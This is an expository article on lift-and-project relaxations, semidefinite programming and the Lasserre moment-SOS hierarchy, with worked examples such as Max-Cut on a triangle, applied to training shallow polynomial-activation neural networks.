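# Lift-and-project relaxations for training polynomial-activation networks: the Lasserre hierarchy and tensor decomposition

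## What does it mean to lift a problem and project back?

Lift-and-project methods are optimisation techniques for problems too irregular to solve directly. They introduce new variables that stand for products of the old ones, solve an easier problem in the larger space, and return to the original variables. Researchers developed them around 1990 for problems with yes-or-no variables and later extended them to problems built from polynomials. Each neuron in a neural network applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to a weighted sum of its inputs. If the activation is a polynomial, training the network is also a problem built from polynomials.

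### Relaxations and semidefinite programmes

Solving an optimisation problem means finding the lowest (or highest) value of an objective function over a feasible set, the set of points that satisfy the constraints. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between any two points on the graph. Minimising a convex function over a convex set is a convex problem. Every local minimum of such a problem is also a global one, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a bad solution.

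Non-convex problems have no such guarantee. The set {−1, +1} is non-convex because it contains two points but none of the points between them. If v variables each take one of these values, there are 2^v combinations. Finding the best one is NP-hard in general, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of other problems for which none is known.

A relaxation replaces the feasible set with a larger one that is easier to work with. Because the larger set contains every original solution, the relaxed optimal value is a lower bound on the true one in a minimisation problem and an upper bound in a maximisation problem. When the two values are equal, the relaxation is called exact, or tight. *Rank conditions for exactness of semidefinite relaxations in polynomial optimization* (Lasserre, 2025) uses the term in this sense. An inexact relaxation is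 still useful because its bound limits how far the objective value of any candidate solution can be from the optimum.

Most of the relaxations that matter here are semidefinite programmes (SDPs). An SDP optimises a linear function of the entries of a symmetric matrix, subject to linear constraints and the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix A is positive semidefinite exactly when zᵀAz ≥ 0 for every vector z, or equivalently when A = BᵀB for some matrix B, so that each entry of A is the inner product of two columns of B. The set of positive semidefinite matrices is convex, because if zᵀAz is non-negative for two matrices, it is non-negative for their average. Under mild conditions on the size of the solutions, algorithms can solve an SDP to within any error ε in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε) (Goemans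 and Williamson, 1995, *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*).

### The matrix lift

A quadratic objective uᵀQu + bᵀu + c in a vector u of v unknowns is non-convex if Q has a negative eigenvalue. Bartan and Pilanci (2021), in *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*, describe the standard remedy, which is to introduce the v-by-v matrix U = uuᵀ, whose entry Uᵢⱼ is the product uᵢuⱼ. The quadratic term uᵀQu is then the sum of all the QᵢⱼUᵢⱼ, which is linear in U. Quadratic constraints become linear in the same way.

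So far this is only a change of notation, since all the difficulty now sits in the equation U = uuᵀ. To relax that equation, arrange the unknowns in one matrix with a 1 in the corner:

```
M = [ 1   uᵀ ]
    [ u   U  ]
```

If U = uuᵀ, then M is the vector (1, u) multiplied by its own transpose, so M is positive semidefinite and has rank one. Conversely, a positive semidefinite M of rank one with that 1 in its corner must satisfy U = uuᵀ. The rank condition is not convex, because the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. The relaxation drops it and keeps the convex condition that M is positive semidefinite, which leaves an SDP.

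Dropping the rank constraint sometimes leaves the optimal value unchanged. In the lecture notes *The Lasserre Hierarchy for Polynomial and Combinatorial Optimization*, Sagnol (2019) minimises the saddle-shaped, hence non-convex, function 11x² + 16xy + x − y² + 2y + 1 over the disc x² + y² ≤ 1. In lifted form the objective is 11U₁₁ + 16U₁₂ + u₁ − U₂₂ + 2u₂ + 1 and the disc becomes U₁₁ + U₂₂ ≤ 1. A solver returns a matrix M whose first column is (1, 0.408, −0.913) and whose other entries are products of these numbers. For example, U₁₁ is 0.1665, the square of 0.408. M therefore has rank one, even though the lifted problem didn't require it. The point (0.408, −0.913) is then feasible in the original problem and attains the lower bound, about −5.38, so it is optimal. With a single quadratic constraint, the lift is exact under a mild condition, but with several constraints it is in general inexact.

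### Max-Cut on a triangle

Max-Cut is the best-known case of a gap. The task is to split a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. In a triangle, two of the three vertices must be in the same group, so the edge joining them is not cut, and the best split cuts the other 2 edges.

To write this as a quadratic problem, give each vertex i a variable uᵢ equal to +1 or −1 according to its group. The expression (1 − uᵢuⱼ)/2 is then 1 if the edge between i and j crosses the split and 0 if it does not. There are no linear terms, so the lift needs only U, and the SDP is to maximise

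(1 − U₁₂)/2 + (1 − U₁₃)/2 + (1 − U₂₃)/2

over positive semidefinite matrices with 1s on the diagonal (because uᵢ² = 1). Set all three off-diagonal entries to −1/2. The resulting matrix has eigenvalues 0, 3/2 and 3/2, so it is feasible. Each edge contributes 3/4, for a total of 2.25. No feasible matrix does better: for z = (1, 1, 1) the condition zᵀUz ≥ 0 reads 3 + 2(U₁₂ + U₁₃ + U₂₃) ≥ 0, so the three entries sum to at least −3/2 and the objective is at most (3 + 3/2)/2 = 2.25. The ratio of the true optimum to the SDP value is 8/9.

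The overshoot has a simple geometric source. Writing U as BᵀB turns each vertex of the graph into a unit vector, and the optimal solution consists of three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Three signs cannot all differ from one another, but three directions in a plane can. The optimal U is not even an average of genuine splits, since U₁₂ + U₁₃ + U₂₃ equals −1 or 3 for every genuine split and no average of those numbers is −3/2. (The second level of the Lasserre hierarchy, which also lifts products of more than two variables, closes the gap for the triangle.)

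Nobody can cut 2.25 edges, so something has to turn the SDP solution into a split. Goemans and Williamson factor the optimal U into its unit vectors, draw a random direction r, and assign each vertex to a group according to the sign of its vector's inner product with r. In other words, a random hyperplane through the origin slices the arrangement in two. It separates a pair of vectors at angle θ with probability θ/π, while the same edge contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the SDP value. The ratio of these quantities,

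2θ / (π(1 − cos θ)),

is smallest at θ ≈ 2.331 radians, about 134 degrees, where it is slightly above 0.878. On average, then, each edge keeps at least 0.878 of its SDP contribution, and if no edge has negative weight the same goes for the whole cut. Since the SDP value is at least as large as the true maximum, the expected cut is at least 0.878 times the best possible one.

On the triangle, the method does better than its guarantee. Each edge crosses the hyperplane with probability 2/3, so the expected number of crossing edges is 2. Practically every draw gives exactly 2, because the three vectors sum to zero and so cannot all lie strictly on one side of the hyperplane. An inexact relaxation can therefore still yield an optimal solution, although the bound of 2.25 is too loose to prove optimality here.

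Before this result, the best proven constant was 1/2, which flipping a coin for each vertex achieves. The new constant, 0.878, is a worst-case guarantee. In Goemans and Williamson's experiments, the cuts usually came within 4% of the SDP bound and never fell more than 9% short. George, Louis and Paul (2025) note in *Triangles Improve 0.878 Approximation for Maxcut* that 0.878 is optimal for general graphs if the Unique Games Conjecture holds, a hypothesis about how hard it is to approximate a certain family of constraint problems. Without the conjecture, the known limit is weaker. Bartan and Pilanci cite proofs that approximating Max-Cut to within 16/17, about 0.941, is NP-hard.

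### From zero-one programmes to polynomials

The name comes from zero-one programming, where the objective and constraints are linear but each variable must be 0 or 1. Balas, Ceria and Cornuéjols used it in the title of their 1993 paper, *A lift-and-project cutting plane algorithm for mixed 0–1 programs*. Sherali and Adams had published a hierarchy of relaxations for such problems in 1990, and Lovász and Schrijver developed a closely related one in *Cones of Matrices and Set-Functions and 0-1 Optimization* (1991).

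To see the common mechanism, suppose the task is now to choose as many vertices of a triangle as possible with no edge between any two of them. Let xᵢ be 1 if we choose vertex i and 0 if not, with the constraints x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1. The true maximum is 1. If the variables may take any value between 0 and 1, the point (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) satisfies every constraint and gives a total of 1.5.

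Multiplying x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 by x₁, which is never negative, gives x₁² + x₁x₂ ≤ x₁. For zero-one variables x₁² equals x₁, so the inequality reduces to x₁x₂ ≤ 0. Let Y₁₂ denote the product x₁x₂. It cannot be negative, so Y₁₂ = 0, and the same argument gives Y₁₃ = 0. Multiplying x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 by 1 − x₁ gives x₂ + x₃ − Y₁₂ − Y₁₃ ≤ 1 − x₁. Since both products are zero, this becomes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1. The new inequality involves only the original variables and excludes the fractional point, which satisfies the three original constraints. The multiplication and the new variables Y are the lift, and eliminating Y is the projection.

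Lovász and Schrijver arrange all these products in a matrix, representing a zero-one solution x by xxᵀ, which squares the number of variables. They then impose the linear constraints that the products must obey and project back. After at most v rounds, the procedure reaches the convex hull of the zero-one solutions, the smallest convex set that contains them. A stronger version also requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. *A comparison of the Sherali-Adams, Lovász-Schrijver and Lasserre relaxations for 0-1 programming* (2001) placed the three constructions in one framework as lift-and-project methods and proved that Lasserre's gives the tightest relaxations.

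Lift-and-project extends easily from zero-one problems to polynomial ones, because the restriction to 0 and 1 can be written as the polynomial equation x² = x. Multiplying constraints together and replacing each product with a new variable works equally well when the original constraints are polynomials. *Computational advances in polynomial optimization*, which presents a solver of this kind called RAPOSa, credits the polynomial version, called the reformulation-linearization technique, to Sherali and Tuncbilek in 1992.

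### Two senses of "project"

Geometrically, projecting a lifted set means keeping every u for which some U makes the pair feasible, and discarding U. *Lifting for Simplicity* (Fawzi, Gouveia and colleagues, 2022) surveys lifts of convex sets, where a lift is a higher-dimensional convex set that has a simpler description and projects onto the original. For example, the set of points with |x₁| + … + |xᵥ| ≤ 1, an octahedron when v = 3, has 2^v flat faces, one for each pattern of signs, and each face needs its own linear inequality in the original variables. With extra variables z₁, …, zᵥ, the 2v + 1 inequalities −zᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ zᵢ for each i and z₁ + … + zᵥ ≤ 1 describe a set that projects exactly onto the original. For v = 30, that means 61 inequalities instead of more than a billion.

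"Projecting back" can also mean turning one lifted solution into one usable point, and the shadow of the lifted set may not help with this. In Max-Cut, flipping every sign in u leaves U unchanged, so a split and its mirror image share a single lifted point. Their average is u = 0, which assigns no vertex to either group. Goemans and Williamson's hyperplane rounds the lifted solution to a split, which may lose some of the value. If the lifted solution has rank one, as in Sagnol's disc problem, the original solution can be extracted from the first column of M without loss. This step is important for neural networks because training one requires finding actual weights, which a bound on the lowest possible loss does not supply.

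### The shallow network and its loss

A shallow polynomial network has d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons. Neuron j takes the inner product of the input x with its weight vector uⱼ, applies an activation σ that is a polynomial of degree k, and multiplies the result by an output weight αⱼ. The network's output is the sum

f(x) = α₁σ(u₁ᵀx) + … + αₘσ(uₘᵀx).

An example with k = 2 is σ(z) = 0.09z² + 0.5z + 0.47, which Bartan and Pilanci use to approximate the popular ReLU activation, max(0, z). Given N inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the goal of training is to find weights that minimise a loss such as the sum of squared errors (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

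The squared error is convex in the network's output but not in the weights, as a network with one input and one neuron shows. Let σ(z) = z², fix α = 1, and take a single example with x = 1 and y = 1. The loss is (u² − 1)², which is 0 at u = 1 and u = −1 but 1 at the midpoint u = 0, so the graph rises above the chord. Lifting to U = u² gives the convex problem of minimising (U − 1)² over U ≥ 0, and its solution U = 1 gives back u = ±1.

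Training bigger networks is non-convex for further reasons. Renumbering the neurons leaves f unchanged, so a good set of weights generally has m! equivalent copies. The average of two copies usually computes a different function. The output weights αⱼ also multiply functions of the unknown uⱼ. The squared loss is a polynomial of degree 2(k + 1) in m(d + 1) variables. With ten inputs, ten neurons and a quadratic activation, it has degree 6 and 110 variables.

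Bartan and Pilanci point out that applying the matrix lift neuron by neuron does not solve the problem. Replacing each uⱼuⱼᵀ with a matrix Uⱼ still leaves αⱼUⱼ, a product of two unknowns, in the output. Absorbing αⱼ into Uⱼ can break positive semidefiniteness, because αⱼ may be negative and a negative multiple of a nonzero positive semidefinite matrix is not positive semidefinite. The number of unknowns also grows from dm + m to d²m + dm + m, or from 110 to 1,110 in the example. Their method for degree two instead lifts the hidden layer as a whole.

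### Fitting and recovery

Guarantees for training such networks are of two kinds, fitting and recovery. Fitting means finding weights that achieve the lowest loss a network of that shape can reach on any given N examples. Any weights that achieve this loss will do. Recovery means finding the unknown weights of a teacher network, which is assumed to have the same kind of architecture and to have produced the labels. The inputs are usually drawn at random from a known distribution such as a Gaussian, and the teacher's weights need only be found up to changes that don't affect its output, such as reordering the neurons.

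A fitting guarantee has to hold for every dataset, whereas a recovery algorithm can exploit the regularity of random inputs and may fail on data without it. A perfect fit also doesn't always reveal the teacher. Let σ(z) = z², and suppose the teacher has two neurons with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and output weights of 1, so that it computes x₁² + x₂². A network with weight vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 and the same output weights computes (x₁ + x₂)²/2 + (x₁ − x₂)²/2, which also equals x₁² + x₂². No amount of data can distinguish the two networks, because they agree on every input.

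Experiments often mix the two settings. Bartan and Pilanci drew 100 Gaussian inputs with d = 10, labelled them with a teacher of 10 quadratic neurons, and compared their SDP with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few examples at a time. In some runs gradient descent ended in a local minimum, while the SDP reached the global optimum in much less time. Although a teacher supplied the labels, the experiment compared training and test loss, so the results are evidence about fitting, not about whether the SDP's neurons resembled the teacher's. With a quadratic activation, there was little reason to expect that they would.

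## How does the Lasserre hierarchy solve polynomial problems?

The matrix lift has a new variable for each product of two unknowns, which is enough when the objective and constraints are quadratic. Polynomials of higher degree need longer products. In 2001 Jean-Bernard Lasserre published a systematic way to include them, now known as the Lasserre hierarchy or the moment-SOS hierarchy. It is a sequence of SDPs, one for each order t = 1, 2, 3, … The SDP of order t has a variable for every product of up to 2t unknowns, counting repeats, and its bound is at least as good as the bound from order t − 1.

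### From points to probability distributions

The task is to minimise a polynomial f in v variables over the set K of points where given polynomials g₁, g₂, … are all non-negative. (An equation h = 0 counts as the two inequalities h ≥ 0 and −h ≥ 0.) Call the minimum f*. If we instead choose a probability distribution over K and minimise the average value of f, the optimum is still f*. A distribution concentrated on one minimiser has average f*, and no distribution has a lower average because f is at least f* everywhere on K.

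This version of the problem is convex, because a mixture of two distributions on K is again a distribution on K and the average of f is linear in the distribution. The average also depends on only a few numbers. For the saddle-shaped function that Sagnol minimises over a disc, it is

11y₂₀ + 16y₁₁ + y₁₀ − y₀₂ + 2y₀₁ + 1,

where y₂₀ stands for the average of x₁², y₁₁ for the average of x₁x₂, and so on. These averages are the moments of the distribution. The problem is now to minimise a linear function over all lists of numbers that are the moments of some distribution on K.

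All the difficulty is now in that last condition, which has no efficient test in general. The hierarchy keeps only the moments of degree up to 2t and replaces the condition with weaker ones that all genuine moments satisfy and that an SDP can express.

### Moment and localizing matrices

The first condition comes from squares. If q is a polynomial of degree at most t, the average of q(x)² cannot be negative. Build a matrix Mₜ with one row and one column for each monomial of degree at most t, and let each entry be the moment of the row's monomial times the column's. If c is the vector of coefficients of q, the average of q² is cᵀMₜc. This is non-negative for every q exactly when Mₜ, the moment matrix of order t, is positive semidefinite. For two variables and t = 2 it looks like this:

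```
         1     x₁    x₂    x₁²   x₁x₂  x₂²
1     [  1     y₁₀   y₀₁   y₂₀   y₁₁   y₀₂  ]
x₁    [  y₁₀   y₂₀   y₁₁   y₃₀   y₂₁   y₁₂  ]
x₂    [  y₀₁   y₁₁   y₀₂   y₂₁   y₁₂   y₀₃  ]
x₁²   [  y₂₀   y₃₀   y₂₁   y₄₀   y₃₁   y₂₂  ]
x₁x₂  [  y₁₁   y₂₁   y₁₂   y₃₁   y₂₂   y₁₃  ]
x₂²   [  y₀₂   y₁₂   y₀₃   y₂₂   y₁₃   y₀₄  ]
```

The top-left 3-by-3 block is M₁, the matrix of the ordinary matrix lift. The 36 entries contain only 15 different numbers. For instance, x₁² times x₂² and x₁x₂ times itself both equal x₁²x₂², so the entries for both products are its average, y₂₂. The SDP must constrain such entries to be equal.

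The constraints of the original problem enter through localizing matrices. If a distribution lives on K, the average of gⱼ(x)q(x)² is non-negative for every polynomial q. This gives a second matrix for each constraint, in which every entry is the average of gⱼ times two monomials. The monomials must be short enough to keep the total degree within 2t. For the disc, g = 1 − x₁² − x₂², the localizing matrix at order 1 is the single number 1 − y₂₀ − y₀₂. At order 2 it has rows for 1, x₁ and x₂:

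```
[ 1 − y₂₀ − y₀₂     y₁₀ − y₃₀ − y₁₂   y₀₁ − y₂₁ − y₀₃ ]
[ y₁₀ − y₃₀ − y₁₂   y₂₀ − y₄₀ − y₂₂   y₁₁ − y₃₁ − y₁₃ ]
[ y₀₁ − y₂₁ − y₀₃   y₁₁ − y₃₁ − y₁₃   y₀₂ − y₂₂ − y₀₄ ]
```

At order 1, the constraint only has to hold on average, so a distribution can place some of its weight outside the disc. At order 2, the constraint must also hold on average after we reweight the distribution by the square of any linear function, which makes it harder to place weight outside the disc.

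The relaxation of order t minimises the linear objective over all lists of numbers that start with y₀₀ = 1 and make all these matrices positive semidefinite. The smallest usable t is half the highest degree in the problem, rounded up. Removing the highest-degree moments from a solution of order t + 1 leaves a solution of order t, so the bounds never get worse as t grows.

Đurašinović, Azzi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Christoffel-Darboux Kernels to Strengthen Moment-SOS Relaxations*, give a small example in which the second order matters. They minimise −(x₁ − 1)² − (x₁ − x₂)² − (x₂ − 3)², with the constraints that each of the three squares is at most 1 and that x₁ ≥ 0.3x₂². The bound at order 1 is −3, which would require all three squares to equal 1. No point achieves this: x₁ would have to be 0 or 2 and x₂ would have to be 2 or 4, and two even numbers cannot differ by 1. Yet the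 solver finds a moment matrix that satisfies every condition of order 1. Rounded to two decimals, it is:

```
[ 1     1.66  2.08 ]
[ 1.66  3.31  3.41 ]
[ 2.08  3.41  4.50 ]
```

Its rank is 3. At order 2, the moment matrix has six rows and each constraint has a 3-by-3 localizing matrix. The optimal moments are those of the single point (2, 2), where the objective equals its true minimum, −2.

### Pseudo-distributions

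The numbers in the 3-by-3 matrix above are not the moments of any distribution on K, but they still assign an "average" to every polynomial of degree at most 2. Such an assignment is a pseudo-distribution. In general, a pseudo-distribution of degree 2t gives each polynomial p of degree at most 2t a number Ẽ[p], its pseudo-expectation, subject to these rules:

- Ẽ is linear, and Ẽ[1] = 1.
- Ẽ[q²] ≥ 0 for every q of degree at most t.
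- Ẽ[gⱼq²] ≥ 0 for every constraint gⱼ and every q for which gⱼq² has degree at most 2t.

These are the conditions of the moment relaxation in another notation, so solving the relaxation of order t means finding the pseudo-distribution with the smallest Ẽ[f]. Lasserre attributes the related term "pseudo-moments" to theoretical computer science.

The notation helps because some familiar arguments about averages also work for Ẽ. For example, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality Ẽ[pq]² ≤ Ẽ[p²]Ẽ[q²] holds for p and q of degree at most t, since its proof uses only the non-negativity of squares. Arguments that need an actual random point x are not valid for Ẽ, so algorithms that use the hierarchy to decompose tensors rely on arguments that don't need one.

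### Certificates from sums of squares

Every SDP has a dual, a second SDP whose solutions bound the first. Here the dual is a search for a proof. To show that f is at least λ everywhere on K, it is enough to write

f − λ = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + …,

where each σ is a sum of squared polynomials (SOS). On K every term on the right is non-negative, so f ≥ λ. The dual problem of order t asks for the largest λ with such a certificate in which every term has degree at most 2t.

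An SDP can carry out this search because a polynomial p of degree 2t is SOS exactly when p = zᵀQz for some positive semidefinite matrix Q, where z lists the monomials of degree at most t. Matching coefficients on the two sides gives linear equations in the entries of Q. *An Overview of Convergence Rates for Sum of Squares Hierarchies* (Laurent and Slot, 2024) shows this in detail.

Applying a pseudo-expectation Ẽ to both sides of a certificate gives Ẽ[f] − λ ≥ 0, because Ẽ is non-negative on every term. So no certified λ can exceed Ẽ[f] for any pseudo-expectation of the same degree. If the constraints include a ball, R² − x₁² − … − xᵥ² ≥ 0, the supremum of the certified λ equals the infimum of Ẽ[f].

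Certificates of a fixed degree can miss true inequalities. Hilbert proved in 1888 that non-negative polynomials are always SOS in only three cases: one variable, degree two, and two variables with degree four. Motzkin later found the first explicit exception,

x₁⁴x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ + 1 − 3x₁²x₂².

Motzkin's polynomial is never negative, because the arithmetic mean of x₁⁴x₂², x₁²x₂⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x₁²x₂². Sagnol shows that it is not SOS by giving a pseudo-distribution of degree 6 with Ẽ[x₁²x₂²] = 0.9348 and Ẽ[x₁⁴x₂²] = Ẽ[x₁²x₂⁴] = 0.8523. The polynomial's pseudo-expectation is then about −0.10, whereas an SOS polynomial's would be non-negative. The negative value also shows that the pseudo-distribution is not a real distribution, under which a non-negative function would have a non-negative average. Multiplying the polynomial by 1 + x₁² + x₂² makes it SOS, so a proof of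 non-negativity exists at a higher degree.

### The triangle at order 2

For Max-Cut on a triangle, the matrix lift gave the bound 2.25 although the best split cuts only 2 edges. Both numbers have short certificates. Each xᵢ is +1 or −1, so xᵢ² = 1, and the cut equals (3 − x₁x₂ − x₂x₃ − x₁x₃)/2. Expanding the squares and replacing every xᵢ² with 1 confirms that

2.25 − cut = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)²/4,

2 − cut = (1 + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃)²/8.

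The first identity squares a linear polynomial, so it is available at order 1. The second squares a quadratic polynomial, so it needs order 2. This second identity proves that no split cuts more than 2 edges, so the relaxation's bound now equals the true maximum.

The same thing is visible in the moments. Let a, b and c be the pseudo-expectations of x₁x₂, x₂x₃ and x₁x₃. The moment matrix of order 2 contains a block with rows for 1, x₁x₂, x₂x₃ and x₁x₃. Because x₂² = 1, the product of x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ is x₁x₃, and the other products simplify in the same way:

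```
[ 1  a  b  c ]
[ a  1  c  b ]
[ b  c  1  a ]
[ c  b  a  1 ]
```

One of its eigenvalues is 1 + a + b + c. The order-1 solution had a = b = c = −1/2, which makes this eigenvalue −1/2, so order 2 excludes that solution. The other eigenvalues are 1 + a − b − c, 1 − a + b − c and 1 − a − b + c. The four eigenvalues add up to 4, so dividing each by 4 gives weights that sum to 1, one for each way to split the triangle (counting mirror images once). If the matrix is positive semidefinite, these weights are non-negative, so they are probabilities, and a, b and c are averages over a split drawn with those probabilities.

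### Does the bound always reach the minimum?

Lasserre's convergence theorem states that the bounds rise to f* as t grows, provided the constraints satisfy the archimedean condition. This condition requires that, for some number R, the polynomial R² − x₁² − … − xᵥ² can be written as σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … with SOS multipliers. Such an expression is an algebraic proof that K is bounded. If a ball containing K is known, adding it as a constraint satisfies the condition. The weights of a neural network have no natural bound, so one has to choose a limit for them before the theorem applies.

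The proof uses Putinar's 1993 theorem that, under the archimedean condition, every polynomial strictly positive on K has a certificate of the form above. For any ε > 0, f − f* + ε is strictly positive on K, so it has a certificate of some finite degree, and the bound at the corresponding order is at least f* − ε. The theorem gives no bound on that degree. It also does not cover f − f* itself, which is zero at the minimisers, so the bounds may approach f* without reaching it at any finite order.

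In practice they often do reach it, and Nie (2012), in *Optimality Conditions and Finite Convergence of Lasserre's Hierarchy*, set out to explain why. Nie proved that, under the archimedean condition, some finite order is exact if three standard conditions from calculus hold at every global minimiser:

- The gradients of the constraints that hold with equality there are linearly independent.
- Each inequality among those constraints has a strictly positive Lagrange multiplier, so relaxing it slightly would lower the minimum.
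- In every direction tangent to those constraints, the Lagrangian (the objective minus the constraints weighted by their multipliers) curves strictly upwards.

The polynomial problems of given degrees that violate the conditions form a set of measure zero. The hierarchy therefore converges in finitely many steps with probability one when the coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. One known exception is minimising a homogeneous version of Motzkin's polynomial, x₁²x₂²(x₁² + x₂² − 3x₃²) + x₃⁶, over the unit ball. Exceptions exist for every feasible set K of dimension three or more.

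Conditions that hold generically can still fail for a structured problem such as network training. The third condition forces minimisers to be isolated. In a network with σ(z) = z², multiplying a neuron's weight vector by any non-zero number c and dividing its output weight by c² leaves the output unchanged, so the minimisers form continuous curves. Nie's theorem therefore does not settle whether the hierarchy converges at a finite order. Even where the theorem applies, it does not give the order at which convergence occurs. *On the hardness of deciding the finite convergence of Lasserre hierarchies* (2024) shows that deciding whether a given problem converges at a finite order is computationally hard.

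### Flat truncation and extraction

Solving the relaxation of order t gives a lower bound, which may not be exact. The usual test for exactness, known as flat truncation, uses only the computed solution. It compares the rank of the optimal moment matrix Mₜ with that of its smaller block Mₜ₋w, where w is half the highest degree among the constraints, rounded up. If the ranks are equal, the solution is called flat, and results of Curto and Fialkow guarantee that the moments come from an actual distribution on K, concentrated on as many points as the rank. The bound is then exact, and each of these points is a global minimiser.

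Schlosser (2025), in *Convergence rate for linear minimizer-estimators in the moment-sum-of-squares hierarchy*, illustrates the test with the function −x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂ for x₁ and x₂ in {0, 1}. Its minimum is −1, at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). At order 1 the bound is −1.125, and the pseudo-expectations of x₁ and x₂ give the point (3/4, 3/4), which is not feasible. At order 2 the bound is −1. A solution spread over all three minimisers has rank 3 in both M₁ and M₂, so it is flat.

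Extraction then turns multiplication into a matrix. All three minimisers satisfy (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0, and this relation appears in M₂ as a linear dependence between columns: the column of x₁x₂ equals those of x₁ and x₂ minus that of 1. On the minimisers, multiplying 1, x₁ and x₂ by x₁ therefore gives x₁, x₁ and x₁ + x₂ − 1. In matrix form:

```
[  0  1  0 ]
[  0  1  0 ]
[ −1  1  1 ]
```

The eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 1, the values of x₁ at the three minimisers. The vectors (1, x₁, x₂) evaluated at the minimisers are eigenvectors, and the corresponding matrix for x₂ separates the two minimisers that share the eigenvalue 1. This eigenvalue computation is unnecessary when the moment matrix has rank one, as in Sagnol's disc problem.

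Flat truncation works reliably only when there are finitely many minimisers. For a real distribution, the rank of Mₜ is the number of linearly independent polynomials of degree at most t, counting two polynomials as the same if they agree wherever the distribution has weight. This rank is at most s for a distribution on s points, so it eventually stops growing, but it grows at every order for a distribution on an infinite set. For example, the minimisers of (x₁² + x₂² − 1)² form the unit circle. A solution spread evenly over the circle has a moment matrix of rank 2t + 1 (3, 5, 7, ...), so no two consecutive ranks agree.

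A solution concentrated on one point of the circle would pass the test. But interior-point algorithms, the standard solvers for SDPs, approach an optimal solution of the highest possible rank, which spreads over all the minimisers. One remedy is to add a small random term to the objective, which typically leaves a single minimiser but slightly changes the problem.

Even with finitely many minimisers, the bound may become exact before the test succeeds. On the triangle, order 2 gives the correct value of 2. The best splits correspond to six sign vectors, and a solution spread over all six has rank 6 at order 2. M₁ has only four rows, so the ranks cannot match until order 3. Lasserre (2025) gives a different test that needs only one matrix. If the rank of Mₜ is at most t − w + 1, the relaxation is exact. For quadratic problems, this test also permits extraction of minimisers.

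When no test succeeds, the pseudo-expectations of x₁, …, xᵥ can still serve as an approximate solution. Schlosser proves that if the minimiser is unique, this point converges to it at a polynomial rate in t, although it may violate the constraints at every finite order.

### How fast the bounds improve

Until recently the proven convergence rates were slow. In 2024 Laurent and Slot reported that under the archimedean condition the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/tᶜ, for some positive c that depends on the constraints. Taveira Blomenhofer, Gribling and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations* that under this condition alone the error is at most a constant times (log t)⁴/t², and that some problems attain this rate. If the gradients of the active constraints are also linearly independent at every feasible point, the optimal rate is 1/t⁴. They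 obtained these results with extensive use of generative AI and supply a proof of each in the proof checker Lean.

For constraints with independent gradients, the best general guarantee from 2025 was an error of order 1/t^(1/10) at level t of the hierarchy, and a paper from May 2026 improved it to 1/t^(1/2). For the cube, where every variable lies between −1 and 1, the known rate was close to 1/t². The new lower bound of 1/t⁴ on the error for the cube comes from the polynomial (1 − x₁²)(1 − x₂²). This product of two constraints is non-negative on the square, but the hierarchy's certificates multiply constraints only by sums of squares, not by one another.

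The slowest case depends heavily on how one writes the constraints. It minimizes x₃ over the part of the unit ball where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are non-negative, so the minimum is 0. The third constraint is x₁x₂x₃ + x₃⁵ ≥ 0, which, together with the other constraints, describes the same set as x₃ ≥ 0 but has a zero gradient at the origin. Writing x₃ ≥ 0 instead would make the lowest-order relaxation exact, because the constraint itself would certify the lower bound of 0.

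Convergence can be much faster for some objectives. Bach and Rudi (2022), in *Exponential convergence of sum-of-squares hierarchies for trigonometric polynomials*, proved that the error shrinks exponentially in t when, roughly, the objective curves strictly upwards in every direction at its global minimiser. Both kinds of rate leave out constants that may depend on the number of variables and on the polynomials. Both are also asymptotic in t, whereas most computations stop at order 2 or 3.

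### The size of the matrices

The reason for stopping so early is the number of monomials. The moment matrix of order t has "v + t choose t" rows, which for fixed t grows like vᵗ:

| Variables v | Rows at t = 1 | Rows at t = 2 | Rows at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 286 |
| 20 | 21 | 231 | 1,771 |
| 50 | 51 | 1,326 | 23,426 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | 176,851 |

Raising the order t takes much more computation even when v is small. At the rate 1/t⁴, doubling t divides the error by 16, but with ten variables, going from order 4 to order 8 increases the number of rows in the moment matrix from 1,001 to 43,758.

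### Problems that need many levels

For problems with v variables, each +1 or −1, an order of about v is always enough to make the relaxation exact. At that order, the moment matrix has a row for each of the 2ᵛ products of distinct variables, so solving the relaxation is no better than trying every combination. Laurent and Slot note that the required order grows in proportion to v in the worst case.

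Max-Cut on larger complete graphs shows how this can happen. With v vertices, the cut equals (v² − (x₁ + … + xᵥ)²)/4. When v is odd, the sum of the signs is odd, so its square is at least 1 and the best cut is (v² − 1)/4. The order-1 bound is v²/4, as if the signs could sum to zero. Closing the gap requires proving that an odd number of signs cannot cancel. This is easy to prove by counting, but Grigoriev showed in 2001 that the degree of a sum-of-squares proof must grow in proportion to v. Laurent showed soon afterwards that Max-Cut on these graphs needs order (v + 1)/2, which is 2 for the triangle.

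The gap in this family is small, a quarter of an edge out of roughly v²/4. In 2008, Schoenebeck published a result with a large gap, building on the same ideas as earlier work by Grigoriev. The problem is a long list of equations of the form xᵢxⱼxₖ = +1 or −1, with random triples of variables and random signs. If there are many more equations than variables, no assignment of signs satisfies much more than half of them. But at any order up to some fixed fraction of v, there is a pseudo-distribution under which all the equations hold.

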